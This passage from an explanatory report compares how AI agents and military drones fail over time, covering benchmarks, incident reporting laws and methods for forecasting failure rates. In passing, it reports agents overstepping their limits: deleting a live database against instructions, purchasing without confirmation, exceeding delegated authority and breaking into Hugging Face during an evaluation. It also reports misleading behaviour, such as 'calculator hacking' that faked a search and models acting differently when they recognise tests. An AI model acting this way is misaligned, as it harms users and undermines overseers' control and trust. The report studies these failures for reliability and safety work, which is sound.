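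To find the source of each error, they reran the same questions with parts of the system replaced. One version used a perfect search to find the relevant entries in the agent's own memory. If the agent then answered correctly, its search had been at fault. Another version gave the agent the relevant passages from the original conversations. If it succeeded only then, it had failed to store the information properly. If it still failed, the problem was in how the model used the information.

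The right repair depends on which step is failing, because a stronger model helped only with the steps the model itself performed. Replacing the model that maintained the memory could make the agent lose facts it had kept, although memory systems based on search were nearly unaffected. An upgrade that lowers the failure rate of a new agent may therefore raise it for one that has been running for months.

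The benchmark doesn't show how fast agents deteriorate in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues planted competing and outdated facts. A real user might create fewer of them or sometimes clear the memory. Still, the benchmark's results are direct evidence that more use can make the same agent less reliable.

### Failure per hour of task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then have an agent attempt the tasks repeatedly. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

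Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of these results in a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He treated an agent as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/H)

and the failure rate per hour is about 0.69/H. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours. It would succeed on 84 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about three and a half minutes.

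An agent's failure rate per hour of work is comparable in form to mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. This rate halves each time the agent's time horizon doubles. The failure rate per task can still stay the same if users respond by assigning tasks twice as long.

The assumption of a constant rate is testable. It implies, for instance, that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent one. The assumption would fail if agents often corrected their own mistakes, because early errors would then do less damage. It would also fail if some tasks were beyond the agent, because it would fail those whatever their length. Each horizon belongs to one version of a model, so a series of horizons describes progress between versions and doesn't show whether any version improved with use.

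### Why a benchmark is not field use

METR cautions that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can operate on its own, and that organisations can't assume they can delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, review these limits and note that agents do worse on less structured tasks. They also describe a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them, although they had expected to be faster. A later METR study of newer agents suggested a speed-up, but problems with choosing participants and measuring their time prevented a firm estimate.

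Benchmark answers can also be wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' accuracy rose and their confidence matched their results much better. Some apparent failures were correct answers that the benchmark had marked as errors.

Users change an AI agent's failure rate by changing the tasks they give it. They learn which tasks it handles badly and stop assigning them, which lowers the failure rate even if the agent stays the same. When a better model comes out, they try harder tasks, which raises the rate. In many settings a person checks the work before it takes effect, so an error that would count as a failure on a benchmark may take only a few minutes to fix. A fixed benchmark uses the same tasks every time, so it is good for comparing models but poor for predicting what users will experience.

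### Failure rates in real conversations

Few measurements from real use compare successive versions of a system on the same scale. OpenAI published a partial example in October 2025. It reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported how often successive models gave undesired replies in a set of difficult conversations about suicide.

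Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. They put the share of undesired replies from ChatGPT's default model at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October to December. The drops followed the release of GPT-5 in August and an update to it in October, a pattern that resembles the National Research Council's staircase.

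Growth in users roughly cancelled out these gains. By the same estimates, weekly American users of all chatbots rose sevenfold, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The share of undesired replies fell by a factor of seven and a half, so the number of undesired replies was about the same in both months. The yearly total rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025.

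These estimates are all rough. The share of bad replies comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging, so the rate in ordinary ones could be quite different. Mengesha and colleagues also had no data for models before GPT-4o, and they applied OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they gave only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew. They assigned most of the rest to "unclassifiable".

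Even this much data isn't public for agents that use tools, so nobody outside a company can fit a curve to an agent's failures as the Air Force's tables allow for drones.

### Why incident databases give counts and not rates

Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, held 1,405 incidents in the version that Mengesha and colleagues used. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another. The count in either can rise because AI systems fail more often, because people use them more, or because journalists and the public report more of the failures, and the count alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

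The chatbot example shows that incident counts can be misleading. From 2024 to 2025, matching entries rose from two to twelve in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD's. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about the problem from the OECD's entries, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. All of these counts rose, while their estimate of the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half.

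The databases also miss most events. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025, with no entry for more than half of the months. NHTSA's mandatory reports contain seven times as many incidents for 2024 alone. Incidents took 170 days on average to appear in the database. News coverage favours dramatic events, so the missing ones are mostly minor.

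Laws now require some reporting, but not enough to calculate failure rates. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. California's law, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, cover only a few developers and the most severe events. Even complete public reports would give only the number of failures, and a failure rate also depends on how much the systems were used. NHTSA's crash reports are mandatory, for example, but Mengesha and colleagues still had to guess how many miles the cars had driven.

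Incident reports are useful for finding out how systems fail. Pan and colleagues use them only for that purpose and decline to calculate rates from them.

### Which systems have improved with use?

The best evidence that AI systems fail less often with use comes from driverless cars. Disengagements per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI between 2017 and 2019, and crash reports per mile fell across the American industry between 2024 and 2025. Waymo has the largest published record, but its injury crashes per mile have fallen at most slightly since the end of 2025. For chatbots, the failure rate in one kind of sensitive conversation fell between model versions on OpenAI's own test.

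No public data show an AI agent failing less often as people use it more. Newer models complete more benchmark tasks than older ones, but in the one study that followed agents whose model stayed the same over many sessions, the agents became less accurate.

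## Which lessons from drones carry over to AI agents?

The case for expecting AI agents to fail less often with use depends on comparing them with machines that have a longer record. The argument from drones has four premises:

1. The Air Force put drones into service early, while they still had many faults, and companies are doing the same with AI agents.
2. People supervised the drones, and people supervise agents.
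3. The Air Force flew its drones more each year, and people use agents more each year.
4. Engineers repaired the drones after failures, and developers repair agents.

Drone mishap rates fell under these conditions, so the failure rates of agents should fall too.

### How well the premises hold

The easiest premise to accept is that AI agents, like drones, enter service early. The Air Force bought the Predator in large numbers while it was still a demonstrator. Rabanser and colleagues describe agents that failed badly in use after internal assessments had found them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it.

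The Predator had its worst mishap rates while the fleet was small, which limited the losses. But a company can release a new AI agent to all its customers on the same day, so many people may be using it when it is least reliable.

People are probably using AI agents more each year, but operators publish too little data for anyone to measure the growth. Growth alone would not be enough to expect a falling failure rate, since the Reaper's mishap rate stayed roughly level for years while its flight hours increased.

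The argument depends most on repair. The Hunter became safer after engineers reworked its control motors, and the Reaper's mishap rate fell after the Air Force dealt with its generators. Some AI agents have no engineers to repair them. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes agents that office workers build for themselves with simple tools. Such an agent relies on a model, a set of documents, access permissions and other software, and any of these can change even if its maker leaves the agent alone. The agent may then keep answering from outdated documents. Its maker may not notice the problem as quickly as a Reaper crew notices a stopped engine, and may have no access to the logs that would show the cause.

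The assumption that failures get repaired is reasonable for an agent that a company maintains for many customers, but weak for one that an employee built and now rarely thinks about.

### People flew the drones

Crews flew the drones remotely, while an AI agent chooses many of its own steps. We may therefore learn little from drone mishap records about how an agent's failure rate will change.

But people also supervise much of what agents do. Rabanser and colleagues note that a person reviews the output of coding assistants and search tools before it takes effect, while the output of customer-service chatbots and unattended workflows is the final action. They credit human review with making coding assistants popular despite their imperfect reliability.

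This reply covers only supervised use, and even supervised agents are watched less closely than drones. Two people watch a Reaper throughout its flight, while a programmer may look only at an agent's finished edit. The failure rate then depends on how carefully the programmer checks. Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong and its user catches eight of the errors, so two get through. If the user comes to trust the agent and stops checking, all 10 get through, although the agent hasn't changed. The drone record can't show what happens as supervision fades, because the Air Force never stopped assigning crews.

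### Models that last for months

The Predator served for 22 years, while the OpenAI models that Rabanser and colleagues tested went from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 in about two years. A developer may replace a model before anyone has learned much about its faults.

Agents can build up experience much faster than drones. If 100,000 people each ran an agent for one hour every working day, they would pass the Predator's total of about 2.08 million hours in 21 working days. A fault that appeared once in 100,000 hours would turn up about 20 times in that period. Someone would still have to notice it, find the cause and write a fix, and those steps don't speed up just because more people are using the agent.

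Some repairs can also remain useful after the model is replaced, because they change the software around it. Examples are narrower permissions, stronger isolation and reversible deletion, which Pan and colleagues include among the possible repairs. A developer who instead retrains the model to remove a fault may have to do so again for the next one.

Failure rates over time depend heavily on how much of each version's improvement carries over to the next. Suppose a developer releases a new version every six months, and fixes halve each version's failure rate while it is in use. The figures below are invented and show failures per 100,000 tasks.

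| Improvement carried over | Version 1 at release | Version 2 at release | Version 3 at release | Version 4 at release | Version 4 after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Half | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

If agents are replaced every six months and no improvement carries over from one to the next, users see the same improvement four times in two years and end up no better off than they were after the first six months. Part of the Predator's improvement seems to have carried over to the Reaper, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for AI agents.

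Versions may also become harder to tell apart. For AI systems that change themselves in use, Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change the system keeps as a new version. Someone other than the system should test each new version and compare failure rates before and after the change.

### One defect in every copy

All copies of a model have the same trained weights, so they share every defect. The nearest equivalent in the drone record is a part that the whole fleet used, such as the Reaper's starter-generator.

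The Reaper's generator crashes came over about four years, which gave the Air Force time to respond. An AI model's defect can cause failures closer together, because it can affect every agent that encounters the same conditions. If a popular website changed its layout in a way that confused the model, thousands of agents could fail on the same afternoon.

Defects in a model also appear less consistently than ordinary software bugs. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words where possible, but agents still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Tiny rounding differences and server load can change the result.

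Shared defects weaken the common safeguard of having one agent check another. Suppose an agent makes errors on 50 of every 1,000 tasks. If the checker fails independently and misses 10 percent of those errors, 5 get through. If both use the same model and the checker misses 60 percent, 30 get through. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their failure probabilities. METR's August 2026 investigation of agents that acted together during an evaluation also suggests that agents' failures need not be independent.

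Correlated failures also make a record less informative than it looks. A thousand independent failures would let us estimate the failure rate to within about 3 percent. If the thousand failures came from 20 defects, with 50 each, there would be only 20 independent events, and the uncertainty would be about 22 percent.

A developer can repair every copy of an AI agent at once, while the Air Force had to modify its drones one by one. The failure rate of agents could therefore fall faster than it did for drones, at least for customers who keep their version up to date. But a bad repair spreads just as quickly, and Pan and colleagues note that an update can damage abilities the system already had.

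### Harder tasks and changing behaviour

People give better agents harder work, which can keep the overall failure rate high even as the agent improves. Suppose an agent fails on 2 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and a tenth of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 3.8 percent. A year later it fails half as often on both kinds, but four-tenths of its tasks are hard, so the overall rate has risen to 4.6 percent.

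If agents' failure rate stops falling as they take on harder work, that doesn't show that learning has stopped, but it is a good reason to count failures separately for each kind of task. Harder work may also make an agent's own warnings less useful. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence was a slightly poorer guide to success on the hardest tasks in one of their benchmarks, though the effect varied between models.

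Attackers are a more serious problem for the analogy because, unlike worn parts, they adapt to fixes. When one trick stops working, they look for another, and a trick that works on one copy of an agent may also work on many others. Developers can learn from attacks too, but they may not learn faster than the attackers. The Air Force's mishap curves leave out losses to enemy action, so they don't show how attacks affect failure rates. Developers should count failures caused by attacks separately and publish them alongside the rest.

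### Matching the causes of drone crashes

An agent's user interface serves some of the same functions as a drone's control station. An approval screen that described one action but authorised several could mislead the user, much as the settings menu misled the Reaper crew in June 2016.

The comparison with drones doesn't hold when people give agents instructions in ordinary language. A throttle lever does the same thing every time in a given mode, but an agent may do worse if a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The Air Force also controlled the design of its drone control stations, while people use the same AI model through many different products, including ones they built themselves.

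For AI agents, the closest equivalent to crew training is user skill. The Nogales pilot's many hours on the older Predator gave no practice with the Predator B's unfamiliar lever. Agent users may face a smaller version of this problem whenever the developer changes the model, because habits that worked with the old model may not work with the new one. They generally need no licence and keep no log of their hours, so it is hard to tell how much their experience helps. But an employer could test whether training helps more easily than the Air Force could, because agent failures are common enough that a company could train a random half of its staff and compare results within weeks.

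A drone losing its control link resembles an AI agent losing its supervisor, except that the drone's computer detects the lost link, while the agent may get no signal when the person responsible for it stops paying attention or changes jobs. Levy and Berger describe an agent that handled sensitive work in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, and who would receive an alert, nobody knew.

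Levy and Berger propose giving every such agent a named owner and a list of conditions the agent must meet, such as being able to reach its source documents and returning all the required fields. Software would check these conditions on a schedule and alert the owner, or an administrator for more important agents. Their prototype gave the expected result in six test scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves, so the test doesn't show how many real failures the prototype would catch.

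Handovers, which played a part in the June 2016 crash, may also have a parallel in AI agents, which hand over work when one delegates a task to another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents at the end of long delegation chains more often exceeded the limits on what they were allowed to do, even though the group completed more tasks. They recommend checking each important action against the original authorisation, because every handover may lose or distort part of it. Drone crews hand over control only a few times per flight, and they can ask each other questions.

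### Who investigates failures, and who counts the use?

The Air Force investigates Class A mishaps, follows up on recommendations and records every flight hour. Reliability engineers call a routine like this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Pan and colleagues recommend one for AI, with records that link each failure to the version of the system, how much people had used it, and the repair. Developers can run such a system privately, but outsiders mostly learn what the law requires companies to disclose.

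The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. The one in Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

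Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives four outcomes that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

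It is unclear how much Article 73 requires today. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed sections. They include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk but not Article 73, so its reporting duty may cover few systems until those rules take effect.

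California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's reporting rules take effect a year later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting. The table compares the EU's Article 55 with the California and New York rules.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Information on use |
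|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Not mentioned in the article |
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery | Not on the list of required items |
| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after learning of the incident | Not on the list of required items |

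Both states also require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's AI law covers far fewer events than the Air Force's mishap rules. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an incident that injures nobody counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The damage threshold is 400 times the Air Force's $2.5 million threshold for a Class A mishap. If the Air Force had used a $1 billion threshold, no Reaper crash would have counted on cost alone, and too few events would have remained to draw a learning curve.

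An incident in July 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the California law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the EU's Act did, but that it might not cover future incidents. Companies and officials may also disagree about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal EU report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act is not entirely clear about the severity required.

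Neither California nor New York requires developers to report exposure. Both require the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (New York's list is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*). The EU's AI Office could use its power to request information to ask for usage figures, but Article 55 doesn't mention them.

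Both states exempt the incident reports from their public records laws. Starting on 1 January 2027, California must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. New York must do the same starting a year later. The laws don't require those summaries to include how much the AI systems were used.

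## How could one forecast a new AI agent's failure rate?

The company that runs an AI agent can forecast its failure rate if it logs every task as well as every failure. Its forecaster could work in six steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down what counts as a failure, how serious it must be and which unit of use to count.
2. Sort the failures by cause, and forecast the main causes separately.
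3. Choose a starting range for the growth exponent, β, from comparable systems.
4. Adjust that range as the agent's own failures come in.
5. Allow for a replacement model and for new kinds of work.
6. Publish the forecast as a range, and compare it later with what happened.

For the first step, the company might count any failure that cost more than $1,000 to fix, or in which the agent used data it had no permission to see. If it changes the dollar threshold later, as the Pentagon did for Class A mishaps, it has to recount the old failures under the new threshold, or the curve will show a false change in the failure rate.

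### From 100,000 tasks to a million

Suppose an agent has 20 serious failures in its first 100,000 tasks, and its operator wants to forecast the total after one million tasks. The number of tasks will have grown tenfold, so the power-law model multiplies the 20 failures by 10^β.

| β | Failures by one million tasks | Rate at that point, per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 71 | 3.9 |
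| 0.8 | 126 | 10.1 |
| 1 (constant rate) | 200 | 20 |

Both drone fleets had a β near 0.55 at the end of their records. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 roughly covers the older drones and the development programmes in the Pentagon's handbook, but none of these is an AI agent. Waymo's injury crashes grew almost in proportion to its miles in the first half of 2026, which implies a β of about 0.9. No public record shows an AI agent failing less often with use, so the forecaster should also give some weight to a β of 1, which means a constant failure rate.

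The count of 20 is also uncertain, because chance alone typically moves such a count by four or five. If β is 0.55, give or take 0.14, a 95 percent range for the total is about 30 to 155.

The agent's own failures then help to narrow β. A starting estimate of 0.55, give or take a quarter of that value, carries the same weight as 16 observed failures. Suppose a curve fitted only to the agent's 20 failures gives 0.9, much as the Reaper's early record did in 2009. The combined estimate is

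β = (16 + 20) / (16/0.55 + 20/0.9) ≈ 0.70

and the forecast is about 100 failures, compared with 159 from the agent's data alone. After 100 failures, the agent's record would outweigh the starting estimate by six to one.

Splitting the failures by cause can change the forecast more than any of this. Suppose 12 of the 20 came from faulty connections to other software, which engineers are fixing, and eight came from users misreading an approval screen that nobody is redesigning. If β is 0.4 for the first group and 1 for the second, the forecast is 30 + 80 = 110 failures. A single curve with a β of 0.55 would give 71. The Predator's record had a similar split in 2006, between equipment failures and operator errors.

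### When failures come in clusters

These ranges assume that failures are independent. If one bad update causes several failures at once, monthly counts will vary more than they would if failures were independent, which statisticians call overdispersion. To measure it, the forecaster squares the gap between each month's count and the fitted value, divides by the fitted value, and adds up the results. Dividing that sum by the number of months minus the number of parameters in the curve gives a factor that should be near 1 for independent failures.

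Pan and colleagues calculated this factor for the California road tests and found it was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Error ranges widen by the square root of the factor, so Pony AI's should be about 1.7 times as wide as a standard calculation gives. The correction allows for the clustering but doesn't explain why it happens, which Pan and colleagues suggest may be due to changes in the fleet or in the mix of routes.

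For the invented agent, a factor of 3 would widen the long-range forecast from about 30–155 to about 25–200. The change is modest because most of the uncertainty in a tenfold extrapolation comes from β.

Clustering matters more in the short run. With β at 0.55, the agent should have about nine failures in its second 100,000 tasks. If it had 20, and failures were independent, a count that high would occur by chance less than one time in 500, and the operator would have good reason to think the agent had got worse. With a clustering factor of 3, it would occur by chance about one time in 25. Counting separate incidents as well as individual failures would help the operator tell a general decline from a single incident that caused many failures.

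### Replacing the model

Suppose the company replaces the agent's model after 300,000 tasks. With β at 0.55, the agent has had about 37 failures by then, and its current failure rate is about 6.7 per 100,000 tasks. If the new model starts with a failure rate 2.4 times as high, as the Reaper did relative to the Predator, that rate will be about 16 per 100,000 tasks.

The successor's later failures depend on how fast it improves. If 16 is its average rate over its first 100,000 tasks and it then improves with the same β, it will have about 47 failures in the remaining 700,000 tasks. The total at one million tasks would be 84 instead of 71. On the same assumptions, the company would have fewer total failures at one million tasks by switching if the successor started less than about 1.8 times worse.

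The ratio of 2.4 comes from one case and may not hold in others. Chance alone could put it anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.6, which would put the successor's starting rate between 7 and 31. A developer can make a better forecast by testing the new model on the old model's tasks before release than by using a ratio from aircraft.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI researchers tried to forecast failure rates for new ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then measured the share of replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and the researchers used these shares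 as their forecasts. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time.

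For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that their replay method was no better on average than assuming each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. For a developer's routine update, a ratio near 1 therefore seems a better central guess than 2.4, although these are rates of bad replies from a chatbot, not of failed tasks by an agent.

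The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

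Replay has an advantage over purpose-built tests, which models can often recognise. When the researchers asked a model whether records came from tests, it identified at least 98.9 percent of the runs from traditional tests and mistook only 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on such tests would be too optimistic.

Agents are harder to replay because their work changes things outside the conversation. An unreleased model can't be tested on a live database, for example, because it might delete data. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was then shown pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the imitation was basic,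 and 49.5 percent of the time when the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code and past tool responses. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public chats. When the same researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

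None of these methods can forecast the rarest failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

### How little a clean record proves

An agent that has never failed still has an unknown failure rate. If the rate is p per task, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the "rule of three", which says that after n tasks with no failures, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 tasks with no failures, that is 30 failures per 100,000. The invented agent, with 20 serious failures per 100,000 tasks, would get through its first 10,000 without one about one time in seven.

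Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy institute RAND. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, and the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to bound their rate.

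Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the first of those figures. But Waymo drove most of those miles after its cars had entered service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could show beforehand.

Software engineers had already found that very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single unit would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 units running at once would take 114 years to produce a first failure.

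They also asked whether a reliability-growth curve could reduce the testing needed. They fitted a curve to each of six programs that programmers had repaired after every failure, then extended it until the predicted failure rate was low enough. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A growth curve can forecast moderate failure rates, but the data needed to confirm very low ones still take too long to collect.

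Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure should put the chance of a further failure-free time t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 100,000 clean tasks, the chance of another 100,000 is one half, and the chance of another 900,000 is one in ten.

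Testing of a command and control system also showed diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. In power-law terms, β is about 0.47, not far from the drones' value. Each repair also adds to the testing needed, because it may introduce a new fault, and one can be confident that it hasn't only after running the program for a long time.

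A developer's track record can inform the forecast when the test of a new agent is short. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no earlier opinion of the method. For a developer with eight trouble-free releases, the chance that the next one is also trouble-free would be nine in ten, which is reassuring for a scheduling assistant but far too low for anything that could kill people.

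Later researchers looked for ways to use such knowledge without overstating it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, and the calculation assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach.

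Suppose an operator wants 95 percent confidence that an agent has fewer than one serious failure per 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the agent must complete 300,000 tasks without a serious failure. If the operator is already 90 percent sure that the rate is below a tenth of that target, about 83,000 are enough. If the operator is only 50 percent sure, the agent must complete about 327,000, so under the least favourable assumptions a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing needed.

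*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that the failure-free tasks must also all come from the version in use. A reliability growth curve, by contrast, can be fitted to data spanning many small repairs.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that simulation had made very long tests feasible, and said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. But they noted that doubts then remain about the test itself, including whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the checker can recognise a wrong answer. OpenAI's 21-fold miss is an example of the first problem, because it came mainly from a mismatch between the test and the live system.

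### Estimating rare failures from small tests

Testers can avoid some of this waiting with language models, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times or alter a copy of the model. Asking only once can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each one 10,000 times.

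Angell and colleagues avoided most of that sampling by altering the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, which gives harmful answers far more often. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. If the copy is 100 times as likely to give a certain answer, each appearance counts as a hundredth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

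The weighting can go wrong if the unsafe copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. The sample may then contain no examples of that kind, or a single example with a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use an unsafe copy. It samples only from the original model and, at intervals, shifts effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

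A different approach extrapolates from a small set of ordinary questions to a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each test question would produce a bad answer, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score of the worst question in a set of n rose almost linearly with the logarithm of n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to sets up to 1,000 times larger.

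When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 questions from 900, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, but such a forecast can still distinguish a risk that will appear in the first week from one that may never appear. The method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and the researchers did not test what happens when they don't.

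Both sets of experiments measured single answers, so these probabilities can't simply be used as an agent's failure rate on tasks with many steps. Searching for inputs that break an agent can't replace these probabilities either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

### Scoring the forecast

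Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before they looked at the real figures. An agent's operator can do the same by dating the forecast and recording the β, the mix of tasks and the allowance for a new model. The operator should also record two simpler forecasts, a constant rate and the previous version's rate. If the curve isn't more accurate than these over several periods, the operator should use the simpler figure.

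One result gives little evidence of whether a 90 percent range was well calibrated, because such a range should miss one time in ten. An operator who forecasts ten kinds of failure every quarter would have 40 results within a year, though they would be less informative than 40 independent results because some failures are related. Littlewood and Strigini recommended running several growth models on the same product and using their past accuracy to decide which to trust, since no single model works for every product.

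### When to abandon it

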